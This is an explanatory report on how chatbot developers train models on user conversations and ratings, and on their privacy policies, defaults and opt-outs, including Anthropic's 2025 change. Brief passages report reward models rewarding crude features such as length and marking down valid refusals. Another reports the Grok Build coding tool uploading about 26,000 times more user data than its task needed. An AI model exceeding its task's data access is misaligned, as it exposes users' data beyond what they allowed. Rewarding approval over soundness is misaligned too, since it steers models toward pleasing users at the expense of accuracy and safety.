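# What AI developers say about training chatbots on user ratings and conversations

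## How conversations and ratings can enter a chatbot's training

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These companies can train new models on people's conversations with current ones and on the ratings people give to replies. Most of what outsiders know about whether and how a company does this comes from the companies' own documents.

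Conversation data is what a user types or uploads and what the chatbot replies. A rating is an explicit judgement of a reply, such as a thumbs up or down, a number of stars, or a choice between two replies shown side by side. An implicit signal is behaviour that a company treats as a judgement although the user gave none, such as asking for a new reply, leaving, or coming back the next day. A paper from Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses "implicit signal" more broadly, including even a heart emoji that a user deliberately attaches to a reply.

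### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also gone through post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

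Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own replies to prompts, a reward signal scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

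The model writes far too many replies during training for people to score them all, so developers often train a second model to stand in for the judges. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, define a reward model as one that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, an estimate of the reply's quality. It usually learns from pairs of replies of which a person preferred one. The most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of replies A and B into the probability that the person prefers A:

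$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

A thumbs down or a heart rates a single reply instead of comparing two, so training on it needs a different set-up. Han and colleagues labelled each reply in a set of conversations with the Meta AI chatbot 1 if the user had put a heart on it and 0 if not. They trained a small language model to estimate the probability of a heart, and used that estimate as a reward signal alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. Only about 0.1% of messages had hearts, so the team raised the share to 10% in its training set of a million examples.

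According to Lambert, the preference data behind the most popular models comes from professional workforces following detailed instructions, rather than from users' clicks. Han and colleagues argue that these workers may not share everyday users' priorities, which is the reason for using clicks. Either way, a reward model learns patterns that go with approval rather than the reasons for it, and these patterns can be crude. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of human preferences and found that the models relied too heavily on features such as a reply's length and whether it complied with the request.

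### One exchange and what a company could do with it

Suppose a user uploads blood test results and asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medication. The chatbot replies that the user should see a doctor first, and the user presses thumbs down.

The click comes without a reason. Perhaps the user wanted a straight answer, or found the tone patronising, or noticed that the chatbot had misread a value. The advice may have been perfectly sound. In any case the company now holds an upload, a question, a reply and a rating, and it could put them to at least five uses:

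1. It could treat the conversation as text to imitate, so that a later model learns to write replies like this one. It could also keep only the question, have a newer model answer it several times, and train on the best answer.
2. It could use the thumbs down as a label for a reward model, which would then tend to score similar replies lower.
3. It could count the click in an A/B test, in which some users get one version of a model and others get another.
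4. It could add the exchange to the material for a safety filter, a separate component that detects and blocks harmful inputs or outputs.
5. It could enter the click in a product statistic, for instance the share of health conversations that end in a thumbs down.

An A/B test doesn't train a model, but its results can determine which model everyone gets. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a candidate on a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, preferences between replies, and usage patterns. Developers can also use such statistics to decide what to reward in training. Han and colleagues compared people's feedback clicks on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A ten-percentage-point higher share of thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, and the same increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds. That result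 was one reason the team chose to reward hearts.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, which combines several of these uses to train the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filtered user conversations for privacy and safety, removed some near-duplicates and passed a selection to annotators, who ranked replies or rewrote poor ones. It also trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. To make text for fine-tuning, it had models reply to real users' prompts and kept the replies that scored well. It then compared new versions in seven-day A/B tests.

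Users' clicks played a supporting role to the annotators' rankings, which supplied the main reward because the clicks remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the five user signals the team tried, it used two, continuing the conversation and thumbs up, to select text for fine-tuning. The team also learned to predict a thumbs down, like the one on the medication reply, but did not use those predictions in the selection.

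Staff or contractors may read conversations to judge or improve replies, a practice called human review. A company may first de-link a conversation by removing the account identifier. De-linking doesn't change what the person wrote, so a patient's name at the top of a blood test stays there. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites press interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely had access to identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

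### Training on chats and training on ratings

In the medication example, training on the conversation and training on the rating have opposite effects. Using the conversation as text to imitate makes a later model more likely to send such a user to a doctor, while using the thumbs down as a reward signal makes that advice less likely. One rating among a million has little effect, but many users may dislike the same kind of reply. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, since users seldom react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data helped only a little, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem.

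Fine-tuning on text, as Lambert explains it, works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and makes particular wording more likely. Learning from preferences works on the whole reply and teaches the model which reply is better, including which kinds to avoid. A bad reply is therefore useful for training a reward model, even though it is a poor example to imitate.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can leak the data used to train its reward model. They put invented file paths, some containing people's names, into examples of computer code. They labelled those examples as good, trained a reward model on them, and checked whether the final model would write the paths out. They found that this was unlikely, and much less likely than when they fine-tuned directly on the same kind of data. Repetition became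 more likely when they skipped the reward model and trained directly on preferences, as some developers do. They tested fairly small models that complete code, so the results may not apply to conversations about health.

A further reason for caution is that some models can repeat material from their post-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with models that anyone can download, recovering both fine-tuning examples and prompts from reinforcement learning. The method needs control over the hidden formatting around a user's message, which closed chatbots do not normally allow, so the attack does not transfer directly to them.

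Training on ratings also uses the conversation, because the model needs the text that each rating refers to. Each example in Han and colleagues' data included up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and whether the reply received a heart. A company that trained a reward model this way on the medication example would use the question about the medication along with the click.

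Either claim can also be true without the other, so finding one in a company's documents reveals little about the other. A company can train on conversations that its annotators have graded and ignore users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or it can count those ratings in A/B tests without ever training on them.

### Where companies say it, and how firmly

The privacy policy is the document with the most legal weight. It publicly describes what data a company collects and how the company uses it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can require a company to follow its policy, and California's privacy law calls for a comprehensive description. Most policies are not that comprehensive. King and colleagues read 28 documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and found that nearly every company described some practices only in secondary documents. For OpenAI,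 they had to read the privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages.

Help pages are usually plainer and more specific. A notice or consent screen inside the product appears while someone is using it, and is sometimes the only place where a company mentions training. King and colleagues found nothing about training in Amazon's privacy policy, but the window of Amazon's Nova chatbot carried a notice that interactions "may be reviewed and retained" to improve services, "including AI models". A company can also use a consent screen to ask for an opt-in, where it trains on the data only if the user agrees first, or to offer an opt-out, where it trains unless the user refuses. These choices mainly apply to consumer accounts (personal accounts, free or paid). Business accounts and programming access usually have separate terms, which typically exclude training.

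Developers write model reports, which include model cards, system cards and research papers, largely for specialists. No common standard governs what goes into them, but they can contain far more information than the policies do. King and colleagues found no clear statement in Meta's policies on whether the company trains on user feedback. The paper by Han and colleagues, with its million labelled examples from Meta AI, is dated only two months after the policy versions that King and colleagues read.

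A training-data summary is a public description of a model's training data that a developer publishes voluntarily or because a law requires it. California's Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, requires one. King and colleagues expected little from the law because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

The exact wording of these documents also matters. In the 13 March 2026 version of its web page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI writes that "we may use your content to train our models". This reserves the right to use content but leaves open whether, how much and in which way OpenAI will use it. OpenAI also writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. This is a factual claim, which could be false. OpenAI's firmest statement is that after an opt-out,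 new conversations "will not be used to train our models". It does not cover earlier ones, and the page does not settle whether a consumer's thumbs down counts as content.

European regulators have long objected to companies saying they "may" use personal data. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) list "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as poor practice, because a reader cannot tell what the services are or how the data would help. Under the guidelines, companies should avoid such qualifiers or be able to show why they could not, and should explain the most important consequences of complex or unexpected uses. Mondaq reported that the same regulators advised Google to replace "we can" and "we may" with direct statements of what it will do. A chatbot company that followed this advice might write, "We attach your thumbs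 down to the conversation and use both to train a system that scores future replies."

In comments published by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the industry policy group CIPL asked the regulators to drop this advice, arguing that "may occur" is more accurate than "will occur" when nobody yet knows whether a use will happen. That is fair for a single conversation. Nie and colleagues say they could not use all of their daily traffic for post-training, so any one chat may have been left out. But a company does know whether it trains reward models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and uncertainty about one user's rating doesn't justify being vague about the practice.

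A company that says it uses data to "improve our services" commits itself to even less, because all five uses of the medication exchange would count as improvement. The phrase covers a company that only tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as one that fine-tunes a model on people's blood tests. When King and colleagues see such language, they assume the company trains on chats unless it expressly rules that out. That is a sensible rule for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but the wording doesn't show what a company did with a particular conversation or click.

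## Default settings and opt-outs for training on conversations

OpenAI can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off in the settings. In 2025, King and colleagues found the same default at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, which moved from opt-in to opt-out that year. They did not study xAI, whose help page for Grok explains how to opt out but not whether training is on by default.

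The pages where the companies set out their rules vary widely in age. OpenAI revised two of its help pages on the subject around the start of June and in October 2026. Anthropic's rules for Claude appear on two undated pages, *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, as they stood in June and July 2026. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is dated 29 June, and the accompanying questions and answers are dated 10 August. xAI now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), whose newest terms for Grok, the *Terms of Service* (2026), are dated 27 October. Step-by-step instructions for Grok's switch are on an older help page, published under the xAI name (xAI, 2025).

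| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) | xAI, now SpaceXSI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, June and October 2026 | Anthropic, June and July 2026 | Google, June and August 2026 | King and colleagues, on policies of May 2025 | xAI, May 2025; SpaceXSI, October 2026 |
| Trains by default | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, as of May 2025 | Yes | Starting position not stated |
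| Switch | "Improve the model for everyone" (name in 2024) | "Model Improvement" | "Keep Activity" | No clear opt-out | "Improve the Model" |
| What turning it off stops | Training on new chats | Future training on old and new chats | Training on future chats | Not applicable | Training on new chats |
| Private mode | Temporary Chat, kept up to 30 days | Incognito chat | Temporary chat, kept 72 hours | Not in the study | Private Chat, deleted within 30 days |
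| How long ordinary chats last | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, plus up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months, unless the user changes the period | Indefinitely | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Human review | Authorised staff and contractors | Safety review of flagged chats | Trained reviewers, with copies kept up to 3 years | Contractors, according to press interviews | Authorised staff |
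| Minimum age | 13 | 18 | Open to some under-13s since May 2025 | 13 | 13, with a parent's permission up to 17 |
| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate terms | Separate terms may apply | Not in the study | No training |

### What turning the switch off stops

Opting out of training may apply only to new conversations, depending on the developer. Anthropic promises not to use a user's previous or new Claude chats for future training after an opt-out. OpenAI, Google and xAI mention only new or future conversations, so their users may also want to delete earlier ones they don't want used for training, although deletion has exceptions. Sending a rating after opting out can also allow that conversation to be used for training.

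Google's Keep Activity switch controls much more than training. When it is off, new chats no longer appear in the user's history, and Gemini loses its connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser, also stops working. A user who wants Gemini to look something up in their email therefore has to leave on the same switch that permits training. By contrast, ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported in 2024 that people who used ChatGPT's opt-out kept their chat history.

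Google has separate settings for recordings and transcripts of spoken conversations. It trains on audio, video and shared screens from Gemini Live, its voice mode, only if the user opts in. Transcripts fall under Keep Activity, which is on by default and allows training. If a user read a blood test result aloud, Google could by default train on the words but not the recording.

European data protection law helps explain the difference. Google cites consent as its legal ground for using the recordings, so it has to ask first. For training on chats, it cites "legitimate interests", which lets a company go ahead without asking but gives people a right to object.

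The main opt-out setting doesn't cover every use. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a separate control for training on "full environments", and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. Gemini users can import chats from other chatbots, and Google treats these like any other activity, including for training. Someone who has opted out at OpenAI and then moves their conversations to Gemini would need to opt out again with Google.

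Grok's opt-out switch works only for logged-in users. Where the law permits, SpaceXSI claims full rights to train on whatever a logged-out visitor types or receives. The 2025 help page makes an exception for the EU and the UK. In 2024, ABC News found that ChatGPT also let people without an account opt out.

Another clause in SpaceXSI's terms seems to conflict with the option to refuse training. Users grant the company an irrevocable and perpetual right to use what they submit "for any purpose", including to improve its products, with no exception for people who refuse training. The option, which appears later in the terms, presumably overrides this clause, since it would otherwise have no effect, but SpaceXSI could have made that clear with a short exception.

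### What an opt-out leaves untouched

Opting out does not remove a user's data from models that have already been trained on it. Anthropic is the most explicit about this, and says the data also stays in training runs already under way. Deleting a conversation has the same limit. King and colleagues note, about data retention generally, that a developer may continue to benefit from deleted data through the models trained on it.

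Safety work is another exception. Even if a user has opted out of training, Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its automated systems to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on how people may use Claude. The opt-out still stops Anthropic from using a chat to train Claude itself. Anthropic keeps the text of chats flagged as violations for up to two years and the scores from its safety systems for up to seven.

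Google makes an exception for anonymised data, stating that Gemini's settings "don't control processing of your chats to create anonymized data to improve Google services". This wording covers both statistics and the text of conversations, but the exception matters more for text. A count of how many people ask about medication reveals nothing about any of them, while the text of a conversation is much harder to make anonymous because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in it.

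OpenAI and xAI have similar exceptions for deleted chats. OpenAI normally removes them within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. xAI's exception also covers chats it has "pseudoanonymized", which presumably means pseudonymised. Pseudonymising usually means replacing a name with a code, which anyone who holds the key can reverse.

### Private chats, retention and human review

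Four of the five companies offer a mode that keeps a single conversation out of training without changing the main setting. These modes are less private than users might expect from their names. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and the account's training setting applies to it. ChatGPT can also use what it remembers about the user in a temporary chat, unless the user turns personalisation off at the start.

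Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and may still have human reviewers look at them to protect "Google, our users, and the public". Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the main setting allows training. That promise covers only improving Claude, so it leaves open whether a flagged incognito chat could be used to train the Safeguards team's models.

For ordinary chats, the training choice can also affect how long a company keeps the data. Google keeps a Gemini conversation for 72 hours with Keep Activity off and 18 months with it on, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Anthropic gives a period of up to five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. In its 2025 announcement of new consumer terms, Anthropic called the shorter period a "30-day data retention period", but according to its help page, the 30 days start when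 the user deletes a conversation, so a chat that isn't deleted can be kept much longer.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for a separate retention period of up to three years. Disconnecting the chats helps protect the user's privacy from reviewers, but it also means that the reviewed copies remain when the user deletes their history.

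The reviewers judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If a reviewer saw the conversation about stopping medication, a later model might learn from the reviewer's suggested reply rather than Gemini's.

OpenAI lists four reasons staff and contractors may read conversations: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters and improving models. Opting out removes only the last reason. xAI also lists improving its models as a reason for staff to read chats, but it does not exempt people who have opted out. All three companies advise users not to type in sensitive information, which is hard to avoid when asking about a blood test, for example.

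### Grok's separate setting on X

Grok also runs inside X (formerly Twitter), where X's terms apply instead of xAI's. The opt-out switch in Grok's own app and website doesn't cover conversations on X, so xAI directs those users to X's help pages.

The setting on X covers users' posts as well as their conversations with Grok. In June 2024 X wrote that it might train on people's interactions with Grok, and by late July it had added their posts, according to MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024). Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Grok still trained on US users' posts by default. The opt-out remained after a revision of X's terms led to rumours of its removal, according to Roboin Blog's *How to turn off / opt out of having your posts used* (2026), though this is a small site and therefore modest evidence.

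Other companies may also train on X data. Fortune (2024) reported that X's policy from November 2024 let outside "collaborators" use people's data for their own AI models unless those people opted out. The policy did not make clear how to opt out.

If someone logs in to Grok's own app with an X account, SpaceXSI may import their X posts and their past conversations with Grok on X. Someone who uses Grok both in the app and on X may want to check the settings in each.

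xAI's privacy policy is a moving target too. ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026), an entry by a service that monitors companies' terms, gives 11 October 2026 as the date of the newest version. The entry quotes a clause from an earlier version about using data "to develop and improve our Service". ConductAtlas files this under training, although the quoted words never mention it.

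### Meta's objection form and its use of chats for advertising

King and colleagues, who took a US perspective, found that Meta described training on conversations with its chatbot but gave users no clear way to opt out. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on EU users' exchanges with Meta AI and on adults' public posts, and would give people a form for objecting. The form reflects the right to object under European law. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would require such a form.

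Using conversations for advertising is separate from using them for training. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see, at first excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. This doesn't require training a chatbot, since Meta only has to notice that someone asked about tents and show them camping equipment. An objection to training would therefore not stop Meta from using conversations for ads.

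Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. OpenAI makes a narrower promise, saying that it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. That would still allow it to choose ads based on those conversations.

### Teenagers and business accounts

Anthropic accepts no users under 18, but King and colleagues note that it doesn't verify ages at sign-up. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, the reverse of its default for adults. OpenAI and Meta allowed accounts from age 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers. King and colleagues' inference that both companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default is reasonable, but it is based only on that omission.

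SpaceXSI requires a parent's permission for Grok users aged 13 to 17. It sets no special rule for these users in its passage on training choices, and it leaves parents to manage the data controls.

OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or its API unless the organisation chooses to share it, whereas individuals have to opt out. If a doctor discusses a blood test through a hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare account and the patient asks about the same test from a personal account, by default only the patient's conversation can be used for training.

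King and colleagues describe this as a two-tiered system in which "paying customers" have privacy by default. That is true of organisations but not of all individual subscribers. Anthropic's consumer rules cover Pro and Max subscriptions as well as free accounts, so subscribers who want to keep their chats out of training have to use the same setting as free users.

Business accounts also have privacy limits. If someone signs up for Grok with a work email address, SpaceXAI may link the account to the employer's subscription, and the employer's administrator may then read what they write. A company can also keep data that it doesn't use for training. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that Anthropic began keeping data from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days to support its safety work, even though it had agreed with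 several business customers to retain nothing.

The same article describes a test in which the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times more than necessary. Users could not have learned this from any training setting. Elon Musk, who heads the company, promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then.

### How the Stanford study holds up

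Much of what people repeat about default training comes from a study by King and colleagues at Stanford University. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

To assemble their 28 documents, the researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened new accounts and collected what users see during sign-up and in the settings. They sorted passages by hand into categories taken mainly from California's privacy law, with some from European law and some new ones for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding. The team avoided using language models for this work because it considered them unreliable.

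The paper's first table shows that five companies trained on chats by default and four let users opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely. Four companies personalised their chatbots, and four allowed accounts for teenagers.

The second table covers eight sources of training data. Google, Meta and Microsoft trained on data from their other products, while OpenAI excluded such data. Google and OpenAI used conversations that people had annotated, and Anthropic and Google used feedback. Five companies used public web pages, and three (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) used licensed data. The remaining rows cover chats, uploaded documents and uploaded images. Many cells are marked "Not Specified" because the policies didn't address the practice or were ambiguous, so the company may or may not have used the data.

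The study disagrees with itself in several places, and the companies' current pages help to settle some of them.

| Question | The study's text | The study's tables | Company pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Google offer a clear opt-out? | No | Yes | Yes, through Keep Activity |
| Does OpenAI train on uploaded files and images? | It may | Not specified | It may, depending on settings |
| Does Google train on uploaded images? | It may | No | Yes, if Keep Activity is on |
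| Does Google keep chats indefinitely? | Some of them | No | 18 months by default, with exceptions |

The table was right about Google's opt-out and the text was wrong, at least according to today's pages. The text was closer on uploads. The two may not actually disagree about retention, since the text covers exceptions such as safety investigations and the table covers ordinary chats.

The study's headline finding is that six companies "appear to" train on chats by default, but the evidence is weakest for Amazon. The abstract counts Amazon among the six, while the table marks it "Not Specified". The researchers relied on the notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot, which is fair evidence that the company reserves the right to train on chats.

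The findings on minors are also inconsistent about Amazon, which allows users from age 13 according to the text but only from 18 according to the table. The abstract's claim that four companies appear to train on children's chats depends on the text's version. The table also shows four companies that allow teenagers, but one of them is Microsoft, which has said publicly that it does not train on data from users under 18.

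Anthropic is incorrectly described in a footnote as moving from opt-out to opt-in. It moved from opt-in to opt-out, as the main text describes. The study's claims about a particular company are therefore best checked against that company's own page before being cited. The broader finding about defaults is more reliable because it is based on explicit statements from most of the companies, and OpenAI still describes the same default in 2026.

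## Anthropic's 2025 change from opt-in to opt-out

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats with Claude only if users agreed first, with a few exceptions. In December 2024, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* called this approach "opt-in". The approach was unusual among large chatbot companies and part of Claude's appeal. Constantinescu (2025), in *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training*, wrote that this promise had set Anthropic apart since Claude's launch.

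### The earlier rule

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 19 February, states "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models", with three exceptions. Anthropic could train on a chat if the user had reported it to the company, for instance by rating a reply, or had otherwise explicitly opted in to training. It could also use chats that its systems had flagged for safety review, including to train models for its Trust and Safety team. It removed the user's ID from flagged chats before this training, but could link a chat back to the user to take action against someone who had broken the rules.

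Before the 2025 change, if a user asked Claude about stopping a medication and didn't rate the reply, Anthropic promised not to train on the chat unless its safety systems flagged it. The user didn't have to find a setting or read the policy to get that protection.

A separate clause let Anthropic train on de-identified personal data "as permitted under applicable laws". On its own, the clause is broader than the promise, but its only examples of training involve rated and flagged chats.

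### The announcement of August 2025

Anthropic announced the change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the coding tool Claude Code when used with those accounts. It did not cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or API access, including through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Because coverage depends on the account, a programmer who works on an employer's code through a personal Max subscription falls under the new terms, while a colleague who does the same work through Claude for Work does not.

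Existing users at first had until 28 September to decide, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* and The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* (2025). Anthropic then moved the deadline to 8 October. Its log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the move as one of "two minor updates" and gives no reason. The announcement now gives the October deadline, although it still carries its August date. This probably explains some of the confusion in other accounts. Zon.it's *Claude usa le tue chat per addestrarsi?* (2026), a guide on a small Italian site, still gave 28 September more than a year later.

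The new terms took effect immediately for users who accepted early, but covered only chats and coding sessions that they started or resumed after accepting. Anthropic could train on an old chat only if the user resumed it, according to a passage from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Will Start Training Its AI Models on Chat Transcripts* (2025).

The announcement does not distinguish between old and new messages in a resumed chat. A user might have discussed a blood test in June 2025, when the earlier promise applied, and returned to the same chat in November with a new result. If that user had allowed training, Anthropic could presumably use the June messages too. Starting a new chat for the November result would have kept the June messages out of training. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training.

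In the same announcement, Anthropic raised the retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. For everyone else it stayed at 30 days after deletion. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) writes about a provider with the same two periods and points out that people who agree to help improve the model also accept the longer storage. Users can shorten it by deleting chats, but then Anthropic can no longer use those chats for future training. No setting lets users contribute to training without the longer retention period.

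### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it wanted the data mainly to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning.

The safety reason is plausible, even though Anthropic could already train its safety models on flagged chats. Flagged chats include false alarms, which can help train a filter not to flag harmless chats, but they don't include the harmful chats that the filter missed. A wider sample could help find those. This is a reason to collect more conversations, but it doesn't favor opt-out over opt-in, since Anthropic could have made the same case to users while leaving the setting off by default. Anthropic explained the five-year retention period only in general terms, as better support for model development and safety.

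In UOC's *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad*, Antonio Pita, who teaches computing at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), saw the change as partly pragmatic, since a company that didn't train on its users' chats would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did. He expected faster and more accurate models, but also damage to Anthropic's reputation as the ethical alternative. Pita is an outside observer, so this is his interpretation, not evidence of the company's motives. It is consistent with the stated reasons, because coding and reasoning are among the skills on which chatbot companies compete.

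A Slashdot reader pointed out that the code in coding sessions can also contain secrets such as passwords, and another replied that these are not hard to filter out. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, and its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says it de-links chats from the user's ID before using them. Anthropic doesn't specify what the filters look for or how often they miss something.

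### The consent screen

Anthropic presented the change to existing users in a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". It had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "You can help improve Claude", which was already on. According to a Verge report reposted by TechYes, a "Not now" button let users put off the decision. After the deadline, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users choose during sign-up.

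BGR explained that users who wanted to refuse training had to turn off the switch and then press "Accept". Pressing the button confirmed the switch's setting and also accepted the new terms, which covered other matters such as device location. Because the switch was on by default, anyone who pressed "Accept" without looking agreed to training.

Anthropic presented this as a choice and told users, "You're always in control of this setting." A good deal of evidence supports that. The pop-up showed the choice to people who might never have opened their privacy settings. Users who refused didn't lose any features, unlike those who turn off Google's Keep Activity. They could also change their minds later, although not for training that had already begun.

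The label on Anthropic's switch, "You can help improve Claude", is fairly restrained too. King and colleagues criticise OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing, because it presents the company's interest as a public good. Anthropic's label also appeals to people's willingness to help, but it names the product that benefits.

Others described the same screen as an opt-out. Wheeler (2025) described a move "from an opt-in to an opt-out consent model" in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in companies' terms. King and colleagues also described the change this way. Constantinescu, by contrast, reported that users "can now opt in", and BGR told readers that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically.

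Wheeler's description is better if the terms are judged by what happens to people who pay no attention to the question, which is the more useful test. Anthropic used to leave these people's chats out of Claude's training, but under the new terms they press "Accept" to get back to what they were doing, and Anthropic can then train on their chats. The new terms were still opt-in for existing users in the literal sense that nothing changed for them until they pressed "Accept".

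Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) goes further and calls the move to opt-out "a quiet change". That is unfair to Anthropic, which published an announcement, emailed its users and showed them a pop-up. Few companies announce a change of terms so prominently. The pop-up's weakness was the position of the switch.

### Whether pressing "Accept" is consent

King and colleagues describe the principle of consent as requiring that people knowingly agree to the collection and use of their data. Some Claude users surely did, reading the pop-up and leaving the switch on because they liked the idea of helping. Others pressed the button just to dismiss the pop-up. Anthropic can't tell the two groups apart because it receives the same click from both. If the switch had started in the off position, users would have had to turn it on deliberately to agree, although some might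 still have done so without thinking hard about what they had typed into Claude.

King and colleagues doubt that users can give informed consent to training, because nobody can isolate what one conversation does to a model. That objection applies whether the training setting is on or off by default. It is a reason to explain the consequences better or to limit which data companies may use, but it doesn't help decide how to design a consent screen.

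European law is stricter about default settings. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In its 2019 Planet49 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that players had not validly consented to cookies when they pressed a button to enter an online lottery on a page with a pre-ticked cookie box. Anthropic's pop-up worked much like that page.

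Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data in Europe, so this doesn't settle whether the pop-up was lawful there. According to Wheeler, the revised policy refers to a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. Google relies on the same kind of ground to train on Gemini chats. If Anthropic does too, the pop-up offers users more than a right to object, but it doesn't have to meet the legal standard for consent. Calling it "the choice to allow" training may give people the impression that it must.

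### How much the starting position matters

King and colleagues argue that defaults are "sticky", meaning that most people don't change them, but they give no figures. Johnson and Goldstein measured the effect of defaults in an online experiment, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. For one group, the state treated residents as non-donors unless they said otherwise, and 42% agreed to donate. For a second group, the state treated residents as donors unless they said otherwise, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate. Changing the answer took a single click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

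The result for the third group is the most relevant to Claude, because the pop-up also made people choose. In the experiment, people agreed barely more often when "yes" was pre-set than when they were asked a plain question, and about half as often when "no" was pre-set. If Claude users behaved the same way, Anthropic gained a lot of data by dropping the old default and making everyone answer, but little by turning the switch on in advance.

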